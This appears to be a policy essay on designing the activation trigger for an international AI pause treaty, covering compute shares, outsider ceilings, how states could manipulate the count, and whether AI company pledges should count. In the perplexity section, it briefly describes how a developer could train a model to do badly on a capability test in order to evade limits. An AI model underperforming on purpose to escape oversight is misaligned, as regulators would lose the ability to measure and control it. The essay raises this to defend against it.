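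On the lead-based view, outsiders are acceptable as long as they stay a certain time behind, so members can slow down only until somebody catches up. An American government that paused alone with a seven-month lead, and needed 100 days to train a new model afterwards, could stop for less than four months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard for an international deal. Under this plan, the United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing.

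This is a reason to want a deal that includes China. Any lead that remains once both have joined is also useful. If the next outsider is two years behind, the members have two years to bring it in or cut off its chips. But governments tend to overestimate their leads. A ceiling that gives six months of warning fails if the certifier's estimate is off by a factor of two, which is about the width of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for most chip sales.

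Sceptics doubt that compute is the right thing to measure. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), mainly through better selection of training data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because parameters measure a model's size, not the compute used to train it. The OLMo 3 model also scored 78% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics contest that Stanford HAI uses as an example, while Grok 4 scored about 93%.

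Lifland's figures give the sceptics better support. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the start of a large training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would do more, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks. If that is right, experiments and the AI models that help run them matter more than the date and size of the largest training run, and a cap on training runs that left research alone would slow members and outsiders very little.

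Running models may also matter more than the formula implies. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as its raw compute, because newer chips are better at this work than their rated speed suggests. An outsider with 50,000 recent chips could run far more AI researchers than one with the same number of H100-equivalents in older chips.

The hardest case for any compute-based condition is an outsider that already has a frontier model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run. Without human help, it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Until recently, that took expert knowledge or special access to the leading models. For someone with a copy of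 a frontier model, F is zero, and they need compute only to improve the model. In 100 days, 29 H100s could reach even MIRI's cap on such further training, 10^23 FLOP.

Compute is still a useful measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that it is an indirect proxy for risk, but tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and they can happen only after the model exists. A state with 2 million H100-equivalents can also do much more with a stolen model than a state with 2,000. Because models can be copied, members have to secure theirs before the pause begins. If an outsider steals one in the first month, its catch-up time is zero, even if the pause covers 99% of the world's compute.

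Denying chips to outsiders is also imperfect. Juniewicz found a gap of about $3 billion between Malaysian and Chinese trade records, enough to buy roughly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. An outsider with that many chips could match the 10^27 run in under ten months. Members of a pause would be better able to stop such traffic than the United States is now, because China would help police it and chip factories would report every unit. They would still need to catch most of it, so the ceiling on any single outsider's compute should leave room for uncounted chips.

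The rule suggested earlier then needs one more clause:

the United States and China have joined, together with states that hold at least half of the compute outside those two, and no other state has more than 130,000 H100-equivalents outside the treaty's inspections

The ceiling on outside compute would depend on the notice period, the size of the frontier run and the state of the algorithms, so the treaty should contain the formula and let the certifier calculate the result. Export controls on chips would have to start with the chip registry, before any state stopped training. Otherwise, outsiders could use the months between signature and activation to buy the chips the ceiling is meant to limit.

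## How the trigger can be manipulated, and the defences

The condition so far names two states, sets a share for the others and limits the compute any outsider may hold. A government could try to distort any of these parts, for one of two reasons.

A state may manipulate the trigger to start the pause too soon, or to avoid a pause without taking the blame. A state outside the treaty gains most from an early pause, because it could go on training while its rivals stopped. A participant that plans to cheat gains in the same way. A leader who expects to win the AI race, but whose voters or allies favor a pause, might ratify the treaty and then keep the trigger count just short of the threshold.

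A premature start harms early signers more than stalling does, because it can leave them below their safe share, while stalling leaves them roughly where they would have been without a treaty. But several rules that prevent a premature start also make stalling easier, so a drafter has to check each rule against both.

### How small states gain weight in shipping treaties

Shipowners can register a vessel under the flag of almost any country willing to accept it. At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistics page from the UN trade body UNCTAD. The largest owners were Greek, Chinese and Japanese. By carrying capacity, the Liberian, Panamanian and Marshallese registries could pass a 40% test like the Hong Kong Convention's without any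 of the main shipowning countries.

The convention did depend on one of these registries, Liberia's. With 17 members it had 29.77% of world tonnage, according to an IMO status list, and with 22, including Liberia, it had 45.81%. *Flags of Convenience*, a page by the campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform, criticizes the weight that such registries carry at the IMO. But their consent matters, because a flag state has legal authority over its ships.

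In 1959, the organization that became the International Maritime Organization had to fill at least eight of the fourteen seats on its safety committee with "the largest ship-owning nations". Its assembly elected neither Liberia, which ranked third by registered tonnage, nor Panama, which ranked eighth. By nine votes to five, the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960) found that the assembly had broken its own rules. The judges chose registered tonnage as the test of ship-owning partly because it was "practical, certain and capable of easy application". Judge Moreno Quintana dissented, arguing that ownership mattered more and required a genuine link between the owner and the flag. If an AI treaty left "ownership" undefined, a court might likewise prefer whatever a register showed.

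Ships can change registers quickly. Lloyd's List's *Gabon deflags sanctioned Sovcomflot tanker* reports that after the United States sanctioned part of the Russian state shipping company Sovcomflot, the company moved most of its Liberian-flagged tankers to Gabon within two months. Gabon's register grew from 0.8 million to 6.9 million gross tons in under two and a half years, according to Splash247's *African flags flying high in the dark fleet era* (2024). Switching flags can also save money. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020* puts operating costs 12% to 27% lower under open registries than under traditional ones.

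Outside pressure on a ship registry has some effect. Cameroon decided to remove several ships linked to Russian sanctions evasion after the European Union pressed it, but ISS Africa, a South African research institute, doubts that registration reforms alone will keep the operators of such ships away. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes flag changes peaking in 2025.

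The Hong Kong Convention's way of crediting ships to countries is a good model for chips only if owners can't choose the country. Otherwise a small state could sell registrations for chips it had never seen and could not shut down.

### Moving chips, or only the paperwork

Companies in a non-member state could make a pause start early by selling their chips to a subsidiary in a member state and continuing to use them where they are. This would cost little more than legal fees. Moving the chips is much harder. At about 1,000 watts each, 500,000 H100s need a 500-megawatt site, which would take months to build. Satellite images could show the site, and customs offices in both countries should record the shipment.

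A drafter could credit each participant with either the compute on its territory or the compute its companies own, whichever is lower. This stops the paper sale, because the chips are still abroad. But comparing national totals leaves a gap. If a participant hosts 300,000 chips that belong to outsiders, and its own companies own another 300,000 in outside countries, it gets credit for 300,000 chips even though an outsider has some control over every chip in both groups.

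Applying the test chip by chip closes this gap. A chip counts toward the participants' share only if both its host state and its owner's home state have joined. Under the ceiling on outsiders, each chip should count against both states. Otherwise an outsider with 240,000 chips could sell half of them on paper to an ally, and both would appear to be under the limit of 130,000. Tracking both states requires a register like the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in which owners record each chip's owner and location and update the entry at every sale. "Owner" should mean the parent company that ultimately controls the chip, not the subsidiary named on the invoice.

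The draft by Scher and colleagues already has a rule of this kind for training runs. It counts a run's operations both in the format actually used and in their 16-bit equivalent, then uses the higher figure, so a developer can't get under the cap by changing the format.

The chip-by-chip rule makes stalling easier. A company in a participating state could sell its chips to a subsidiary in an outside country and remove them from the count overnight. The treaty should therefore ignore any change in a chip's ownership in the twelve months before the count unless the chip has also moved.

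The activation condition has to count chips that have really moved to a country outside the treaty, because that country could train with them. Suppose the United States ratified the treaty and then openly licensed the sale of 150,000 H100-equivalents to an outside country that admits no inspectors. That country would exceed the ceiling, so the pause couldn't start, and American chip companies would profit from the sale. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that one US export rule could permit the sale of up to a million chips to China, nearly all of them H200s.

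Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice of any chip transfer and approval from the agreement's technical body. Those duties begin only after their agreement enters into force, so a conditional pause would have to impose them earlier, when states register their chips. During the count, participants should also freeze transfers to and from outsiders. Freezing every delivery in the world would be too costly, since a 60-day count would hold up about 8 million H100-equivalents if the world had 50 million and the stock grew 2.5-fold a year.

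### False declarations

A participant that wanted to start the pause could declare chips that don't exist. This is the easiest lie to catch, because the draft's register lists the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of chips in large clusters. Inspectors could visit the site and check any serial numbers against factory records.

A participant that wanted to stall, or to keep chips for secret training, would declare too few and might claim that it had scrapped the rest. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. They would also forbid members to split up clusters or move chips between sites to escape monitoring, and require them to update their registers at least every 90 days.

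Countries outside the treaty are the harder problem, because they don't have to declare their compute and a low estimate of it helps the pause start without them. The certifier would have to look for chips that left a factory and never appeared anywhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not assign to a particular company, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is far above the 130,000 ceiling, which would therefore depend on intelligence agencies finding most of the remaining chips.

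### What 500,000 chips would change

Let W be the world's compute, s the participants' share of it, and m the compute that somebody moves or misreports. Moving m from an outsider to a participant raises the share by m/W. If an outsider hides m, the share rises by about s·m/W, because the reported total shrinks. If a participant invents m, the share rises by about (1 − s)·m/W, because the invented compute also raises the reported total.

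The next table uses the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted at the end of 2025, a true share of 80%, and 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the last column, the certifier divides the participants' chips by a world total taken from factory records.

| Manipulation | Change if the certifier adds up all countries' chips | Change if the total comes from factory records |
|---|---|---|
| Chips move from an outsider to a participant | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |
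| An outsider hides chips | +2.4 | 0 |
| A participant invents chips | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| A participant hides chips | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Chips move from a participant to an outsider | −2.9 | −2.9 |

Using factory records prevents outsiders from distorting the share through concealment, but it makes a participant's lies about five times as effective. The trade-off is still worthwhile because inspectors can visit participants.

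A shift of 2.9 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Before any inspections, the standard error at a share of 80% is about 5 points. Good factory records and declarations reduce it to about 1.8 points, at which a shift of 2.9 would look suspicious but would not prove manipulation. Unlike random error, manipulation pushes the count in one direction, and a manipulator can wait until the count is close.

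A shift of 2.9 percentage points would have eliminated the margin by which the ballast water convention met its condition for entry into force, and about three quarters of the Paris Agreement's margin.

| Treaty | Threshold | Share when it was met | Margin | The same margin in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballast water convention | 35% | 35.14% | 0.14 points | 25,000 |
| Paris Agreement | 55% | 58.82% | 3.8 | 650,000 |
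| Hong Kong Convention | 40% | 45.81% | 5.8 | 990,000 |
| International Monetary Fund | 65% | About 77% | About 12 | 2 million |

(The last column applies each margin to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.)

The treaty should therefore require a margin above the safe share. If the participants need a true share of 80% and the certifier has good factory records, a margin of about 3 points would make them 95% sure despite measurement error, and another 3 would cover 500,000 manipulated chips. The pause should then start only if the certifier reports at least 86%. But that threshold gives a veto to any state with more than 14% of the world's compute, and makes it easier for other states to stall.

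If the world's stock grew to 50 million H100-equivalents, the same 500,000 chips would shift a world share by only one point. But the condition recommended here measures the share only among countries other than the United States and China, which hold 10% to 18% of the total. In a world of 17.1 million, moving 500,000 chips from an outsider to a participant within that group would change its share by 16 to 29 points. Even in a world of 50 million, the change would be 6 to 10 points. One large transfer could therefore raise the participants' share from 45% to more than half, so the threshold should be higher, perhaps 60% instead of half. The ceiling on each outsider protects members more, because it applies whatever happens to the share.

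### Ratifications that change little

If the trigger requires a set number of states, the easiest way to reach it is to add states with no AI industry. A government that wanted an early start could offer small allies aid or trade terms in return for ratifying. These ratifications would be public but would break no rule. The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling has landlocked members, including Serbia and Luxembourg, and each counted as much toward the required fifteen states as Liberia, which has one of the largest shipping registries.

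The convention that founded the IMO, reproduced by i-law, had a better rule. It required 21 states to join, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. Governments adopted the convention in 1948, and it took effect in 1958. An AI treaty could similarly require a number of states that each host a minimum amount of compute, although this would require some of the measurement that a simple count of states avoids. If the condition is instead based on shares of compute, recruiting small allies does little to meet it, provided that those allies can't increase their shares by registering other countries' chips.

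A government can sign a treaty without ratifying it, as the United States and China have done with the nuclear test ban, and so appear willing while committing to very little. The trigger should count a state only once it has ratified and filed its first declaration of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days after entry into force for that declaration, which would be too late if the trigger depends on it. A government could still ratify and then delay its declaration, so the certifier should publish a list of states whose declarations are missing.

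Ratification doesn't guarantee that a government has the legal power to stop its companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress passed the law applying it to American industry only in 1998. A ratification of the pause should count only once the domestic law is ready to take effect on activation.

States can also weaken their promises with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change some of a treaty's effects for the state that makes them. Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article on reservations. A pause treaty should forbid them, because even a narrow one could exempt a large amount of compute. If the United States held 75% of 50 million H100-equivalents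 and exempted the tenth of its share that its military used, the exemption would cover 3.75 million, nearly 30 times the ceiling for an outsider.

A ban on reservations doesn't stop a state from creating an exemption in its own law. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the 1998 American law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A pause treaty could treat any compute a state withholds from inspection, for whatever reason, as outside compute. The certifier would subtract it from the participants' share and test it against the ceiling. A government with a large secret military cluster would then have to open it to inspection or be responsible for blocking the pause.

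Some exemptions are reasonable. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body they propose approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Leaving the decision to a shared body prevents each state from writing its own exemptions.

### A rush of training before activation

A state that finishes a much larger training run in the last month before the pause starts keeps its new lead for as long as the pause lasts, even though the run doesn't change the count. Its rival then has a reason to delay the pause until it has caught up.

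The condition makes a rush easier to plan because everyone can see the count approaching the threshold. A delay between meeting the condition and starting the pause gives developers more time. With the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025, a developer could perform about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the 60 days that Miotti's model treaty allows, more than three times the frontier run assumed in the catch-up estimates. The test ban's 180-day delay would allow about 10^28 FLOP.

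Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute in a 10^27 FLOP run. This limit penalizes a developer whose rushed model is unfinished when the pause begins, but it has much less effect on one that finishes in time.

Requiring each state to stop large runs as soon as it ratified would prevent the rush, but it would also bind early signers before their rivals, which the condition is meant to avoid. A better rule would set a cut-off date. Participants could keep training until activation, but once the pause began, they would have to lock away any model above the cap whose training had started after the cut-off. If the pause never began, they would keep all their models. Before the count, participants could also report their largest runs to one another, as Scher and colleagues suggest for an early stage of cooperation between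 the United States and China.

The cut-off can't undo what researchers learn from a rushed run, and inspectors would find it very hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model. The most dependable protection is therefore to keep the delay between certification and activation short. It could be as little as a week if companies had already registered their chips and prepared to stop.

### Which conditions resist which methods

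| Method | Number of states | Named states | Share of world compute | United States, China, half of the rest and a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips, really or on paper | Count unchanged | Count unchanged | 2.9 points for 500,000 chips | Can decide the test for the other states |
| False declarations | Count unchanged | Count unchanged | Up to 2.9 points for 500,000 chips | Outsiders may hide under the ceiling |
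| Adding states with no AI industry | Can meet the condition | No effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Reservations and military exemptions | Count unchanged | Count unchanged | Lower the share if the treaty subtracts them | Count against the ceiling |
| Training before activation | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |

The trigger can be manipulated without changing the count. If the condition named only the United States and China, American companies could move a million chips to an outside country before the pause, and the condition would still be satisfied. Naming states works best against false figures and small allies, while the ceiling covers chips in countries the list leaves out.

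A treaty, however well drafted, can't make an unwilling government ratify, stop a participant that ratified in good faith from changing its mind after an election, or oblige an outsider to reveal a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues recommend that states use their intelligence services to estimate each other's compute before the agreement enters into force. The United States and China would probably do so anyway, and each is likely to delay ratification until its own analysts are satisfied, whatever the certifier reports.

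## Whether AI companies' own pledges should count

Governments have no pause treaty to sign, but frontier AI companies have begun to make promises about their own pace. On 6 December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post that neither the company nor the American industry should pause alone, but that "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post. His statement resembles the promise an early signatory would make, and a drafter short of ratifications might want to count it toward the activation condition.

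### What the companies have promised

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, Anthropic promised to delay a model if it became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, whatever rivals did. In version 3.0, issued in February 2026, the company dropped the promise to pause on its own, made some commitments depend on other developers, and set out what the whole industry would have to do to keep risks low. Critics called this a broken promise on which people had based career decisions. Defenders replied that a new kind of policy was bound to change.

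In June Anthropic called for developers to set up a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious ones carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, proposed three steps:

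1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI, later endorsed Amodei's essay, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), but an endorsement isn't a pledge to do anything.

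On 30 November, six days before the post supporting a global pause, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two statements are consistent if the November one was about the world as it is and the December one about a deal Amodei thinks very unlikely. But a certifier deciding whether Anthropic had pledged to pause would reach a different answer from each.

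In the December post, Amodei also forecasts a slowdown without a treaty. Democracies would regulate their companies, while export controls and better lab security would hold China back. China would restrain itself a little because AI threatens the Communist Party's control, and the two sides would negotiate a few limits, such as bans on the worst military uses.

OpenAI has proposed shared limits for AI companies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 23 November 2026). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked the labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control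 of the future*, presents these limits as a way to keep building smarter AI, so it isn't a proposal to pause.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N pieces, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. A developer could stay under a capability limit by training its model to predict the test text badly, so inspectors would have to keep the text secret. Perplexity measures a model, so it might help define what a pause forbids, but it can't show whether enough states have joined.

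Other developers have made promises too. In September 2026 six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei describes as advocating steps like the embedded evaluators across the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a promise that is stronger on paper. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself.

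### Whether a treaty could rely on these pledges

A trigger needs a condition that someone other than the party making the promise can check, and a promise that lasts long enough for other states to rely on it.

| Statement | Condition | Who judges it | Can the company change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | For some commitments, what other developers do | Anthropic | Yes |
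| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators check compliance | Yes |
| Amodei's December post | A global, verifiable pause that includes China | Unspecified | Yes |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Agreement among the labs | Still to be agreed | There is nothing yet to change |
| Seoul commitments | Risks above the company's own thresholds | The company | Yes |

Amodei's December condition comes closest to a usable trigger because it names China, but the rest is vague. A "truly global" pause could require all 193 members of the United Nations or only the countries with large data centers, and "verifiable" doesn't specify how accurate the verification must be. Anthropic could accept or reject almost any real treaty without contradicting the post. The European Union had the same freedom with its 30% climate pledge.

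A company can also drop a pledge more easily than a state can leave a treaty it has ratified. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy without anyone else's consent. A treaty binds later governments until they withdraw by the agreed procedure, but a blog post doesn't bind a company's next chief executive or a buyer. Ownership in this industry changes quickly. SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, and International Business Times reports that OpenAI is preparing to do so in 2027. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against profit but doesn't oblige them to stop training because the founder once said they should. American regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers, but a fine two years later wouldn't help a state that had stopped its own developers in the meantime.

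Counting a pledge like Amodei's would also be circular. Anthropic would pause once the global pause was real, and the treaty would start the pause once Anthropic and enough others had promised to stop. If each had to happen first, the pause would never start. A treaty among states avoids this because each ratification is complete when a government deposits it, and only the duty to stop is postponed. A company could do the same by signing an irrevocable undertaking that took effect on the certifier's finding. None of the statements in the table is such an undertaking.

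### Counting the same chips twice

Even a firm pledge would add little to a share condition, because a company's chips are already counted in some country's total. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the United States has ratified with 15 million of them, and China has stayed out. Suppose also that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use only compute located in the United States, which is roughly true. Together they use about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A careless certifier who added that number to the American figure would count those chips twice.

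| What the certifier adds up | Million H100-equivalents | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| American compute | 15.0 | 75% |
| With the three companies added | 18.3 | 91.5% |
| With Colossus 1 also listed by Anthropic | 18.6 | 93% |
| Compute the pause really covers | 15.0 | 75% |

The bottom two additions are entirely mistaken. They let the United States pass a 90% threshold with no other country and only three company pledges, although no group without China could pass it on the figures used earlier.

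The Colossus 1 row is based on a 2026 contract in which Anthropic agreed to rent that entire Tennessee data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. If both companies pledged and each listed the compute it controls, the same chips would be counted three times, for xAI as the owner, for Anthropic as the user and for the United States.

Crediting chips only to states, as suggested earlier, removes the overlap, because the companies' pledges then add nothing whenever their home state has joined.

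If the company's home state hasn't joined, the chips at least won't have been counted already. But if Anthropic stopped training and gave up its leases, cloud companies such as Amazon and Google would still own the chips and have a strong incentive to rent them to someone else. Demand is strong, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. Colossus 1 shows how quickly a rival takes up spare capacity. A lab's pledge therefore reduces outside compute only if the cloud owner makes the same promise.

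Google and Meta own most of the compute they use, but it would still be hard to tell how much of it a pledge by their frontier labs would cover. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest is split between Google DeepMind and products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of the total. Meta owned 2.3 million, and outside estimates put frontier AI's share of its compute at about half in mid-2025. Either company could also honor its lab's pledge while moving the work it covers to another division.

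The labs also don't control enough compute to bring about a worldwide pause by themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used 20% to 30% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, and the labs inside Google and Meta perhaps another 15%. If all five stopped, more than half of the world's working AI chips would still belong to others who had made no pledge.

The labs' share of the world's AI compute is growing. In an Epoch AI illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect growth at that pace to last, because it would soon require the whole industry to spend far more. But if the two companies get even halfway to 80%, their decisions will matter much more than they do now.

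### Whether a company should stop before others do

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a company should wait for a deal before stopping. In the fall of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that a safety-minded company or country must stop at once, whether or not others follow, and that its staff should quit. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

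Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Alexander's argument in a critical reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander calls a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A would be best but probably won't happen, so the world's chances depend heavily on Plan C, which works better if the people running the leading companies take the danger seriously. If only those companies stop and their most worried employees leave, the least careful people will remain at the frontier. Alexander thinks this would damage Plan C without helping Plan A.

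*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer to critics. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to reach one.

Much of the case against SURA depends on how bad Plan C is. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same race it is meant to improve. In Plan C, the careful companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to work on safety. Their less careful rivals also say they are the good side and must get there first. Mowshowitz grants that a global pause may well fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, but he thinks reasonable forms of unilateral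 stopping would probably help under either plan and that the practical differences are smaller than they look.

The objection most relevant to an activation condition is in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026), where Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause. In the better version, a company announces that it has stopped capability research and moves the staff to safety work and products. If this doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and adjust the definition as others join.

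Irving denies that a promise to stop if others stop is strictly easier to obtain than a decision to stop now, even though the promise requires no action until the condition is met. A company can decide to stop today without judging its rivals. To keep a conditional promise, it has to act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and how they will respond, and companies seldom act on evidence of that kind. If Anthropic promised to stop once OpenAI and Google had, its managers would have to decide whether a delayed training run at OpenAI was a pause or a chip shortage, and whether Google's small experiments were a continuation of the race. Each doubt would be a reason to keep going, and the company would be earning money while they decided.

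This is a good argument against letting companies judge whether the conditions of their own pledges have been met. It is much weaker against a treaty, where a certifier has the job of resolving ambiguous evidence and deciding whether the condition has been met, and the pause then takes effect by law.

Under Irving's plan, a company that stops first loses ground to its rivals while it waits to see what they do, a risk that a conditional pause removes. Restarting limits the loss, but the company could not stop for long. By the estimates given earlier, the United States could stop alone for less than four months before it had to resume to keep its lead over China. A single company would probably have less time, since its closest American rivals are nearer to it than China is. A few months is enough to attract attention, but probably not enough to negotiate a treaty.

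A company that paused unilaterally would help negotiators by producing a working definition of a pause and a record of which research people found ways to continue. Such a pause would be welcome, but it should not count toward the threshold. If it did, a government could have its companies announce a pause, take the credit and never ratify the agreement.

### The antitrust problem

Alexander's second choice, a pause agreed among companies, faces legal risk under competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In the September essay, Amodei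 concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit output. Similar public statements aren't in themselves an agreement. The subscribers will have to show that the companies reached an understanding, which is difficult if each chief executive came to favor slowing down independently.

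A formal company pact would give antitrust plaintiffs strong evidence. If five labs signed a pact to stop training once labs with 60% of frontier compute had joined, it would be a written agreement among competitors to restrict output. A more precise activation condition would make that evidence clearer. The safety motive might not protect the companies, because American courts have been reluctant to accept the defense that competition itself is harmful.

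Antitrust law allows companies to lobby jointly for a statute or a treaty, even one that would restrict competition, and obeying a law that requires them to stop isn't a conspiracy. A promise to stop when a treaty takes effect is therefore legally safer for a company than a promise to stop when its rivals do. This gives companies a reason to prefer a condition that depends on states, which is also the kind that a certifier can check.

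### Four rules for a treaty

The simplest rule is to ignore company pledges. The treaty loses no real coverage, because once a state has joined with its domestic law in place, its companies must stop whether or not they promised to. The rule also avoids double counting and gives no company a say over when the pause begins. OpenAI seems to accept this last point, since its June 2026 proposal for American legislation, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, holds that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab or company.

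A drafter could instead count a company's pledge when its home state guarantees it. This would matter mainly under the ceiling on outside compute. Suppose a country outside the treaty has 200,000 H100-equivalents, 120,000 of them owned by one company. The country is over the 130,000 ceiling, so it would block the pause. If its government made the company's pledge enforceable by law and let inspectors in, only 80,000 would remain outside, and the pause could begin. The guarantee would need to cover both the data center's owner and the lab using it, and the government would have to give as much notice to cancel it as a member must give to leave the treaty.

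Such a guarantee might also help with Taiwan. Its government can't join most treaties, but it could pass a law requiring TSMC to keep a pledge about who it supplies with AI chips. Beijing might object to that too, though a company's pledge raises fewer questions about statehood than Taiwan's government signing a treaty.

Governments might offer guarantees to avoid joining the pause. A state with several large companies could guarantee the weakest and leave the strongest unrestricted. The rule should therefore remove only the guaranteed chips from the ceiling and add nothing to the participants' share.

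Another possibility is a separate threshold for companies, so that the pause would start only after enough states had ratified and labs with, say, 30% of the world's working compute had pledged. Meeting it would show that the industry was ready, but the labs' shares are hard to measure. Epoch AI puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI anywhere between 20% and 30%, depending on how long new chips take to install, so the same three pledges might or might not be enough. The threshold would also give individual labs a veto. If the five leading labs hold 35%, any lab with more than 5% could block a threshold of 30%, and OpenAI alone has 10% to 15%. The shareholders of one company could then stop the pause from starting even if the United States and China had both ratified the treaty. The labs' pledges would also have to depend on one another, which raises the antitrust problem again.

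The last rule treats pledges as evidence. A company's disclosures can make the certifier's estimates much more accurate. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centers it rents (0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025), which let Epoch AI estimate how many chips it had. Google DeepMind publishes no such figure, and Epoch AI isn't sure whether the lab had more compute than OpenAI. Embedded evaluators would know even more, and could tell the certifier whether a company had prepared to stop or was rushing to finish a large run before the pause began.

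A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, perhaps just when the count is close. States should therefore require this access by law during the registration stage. The certifier could then use the evaluators' reports to correct its estimates, but a company's promise to stop would never raise a share.

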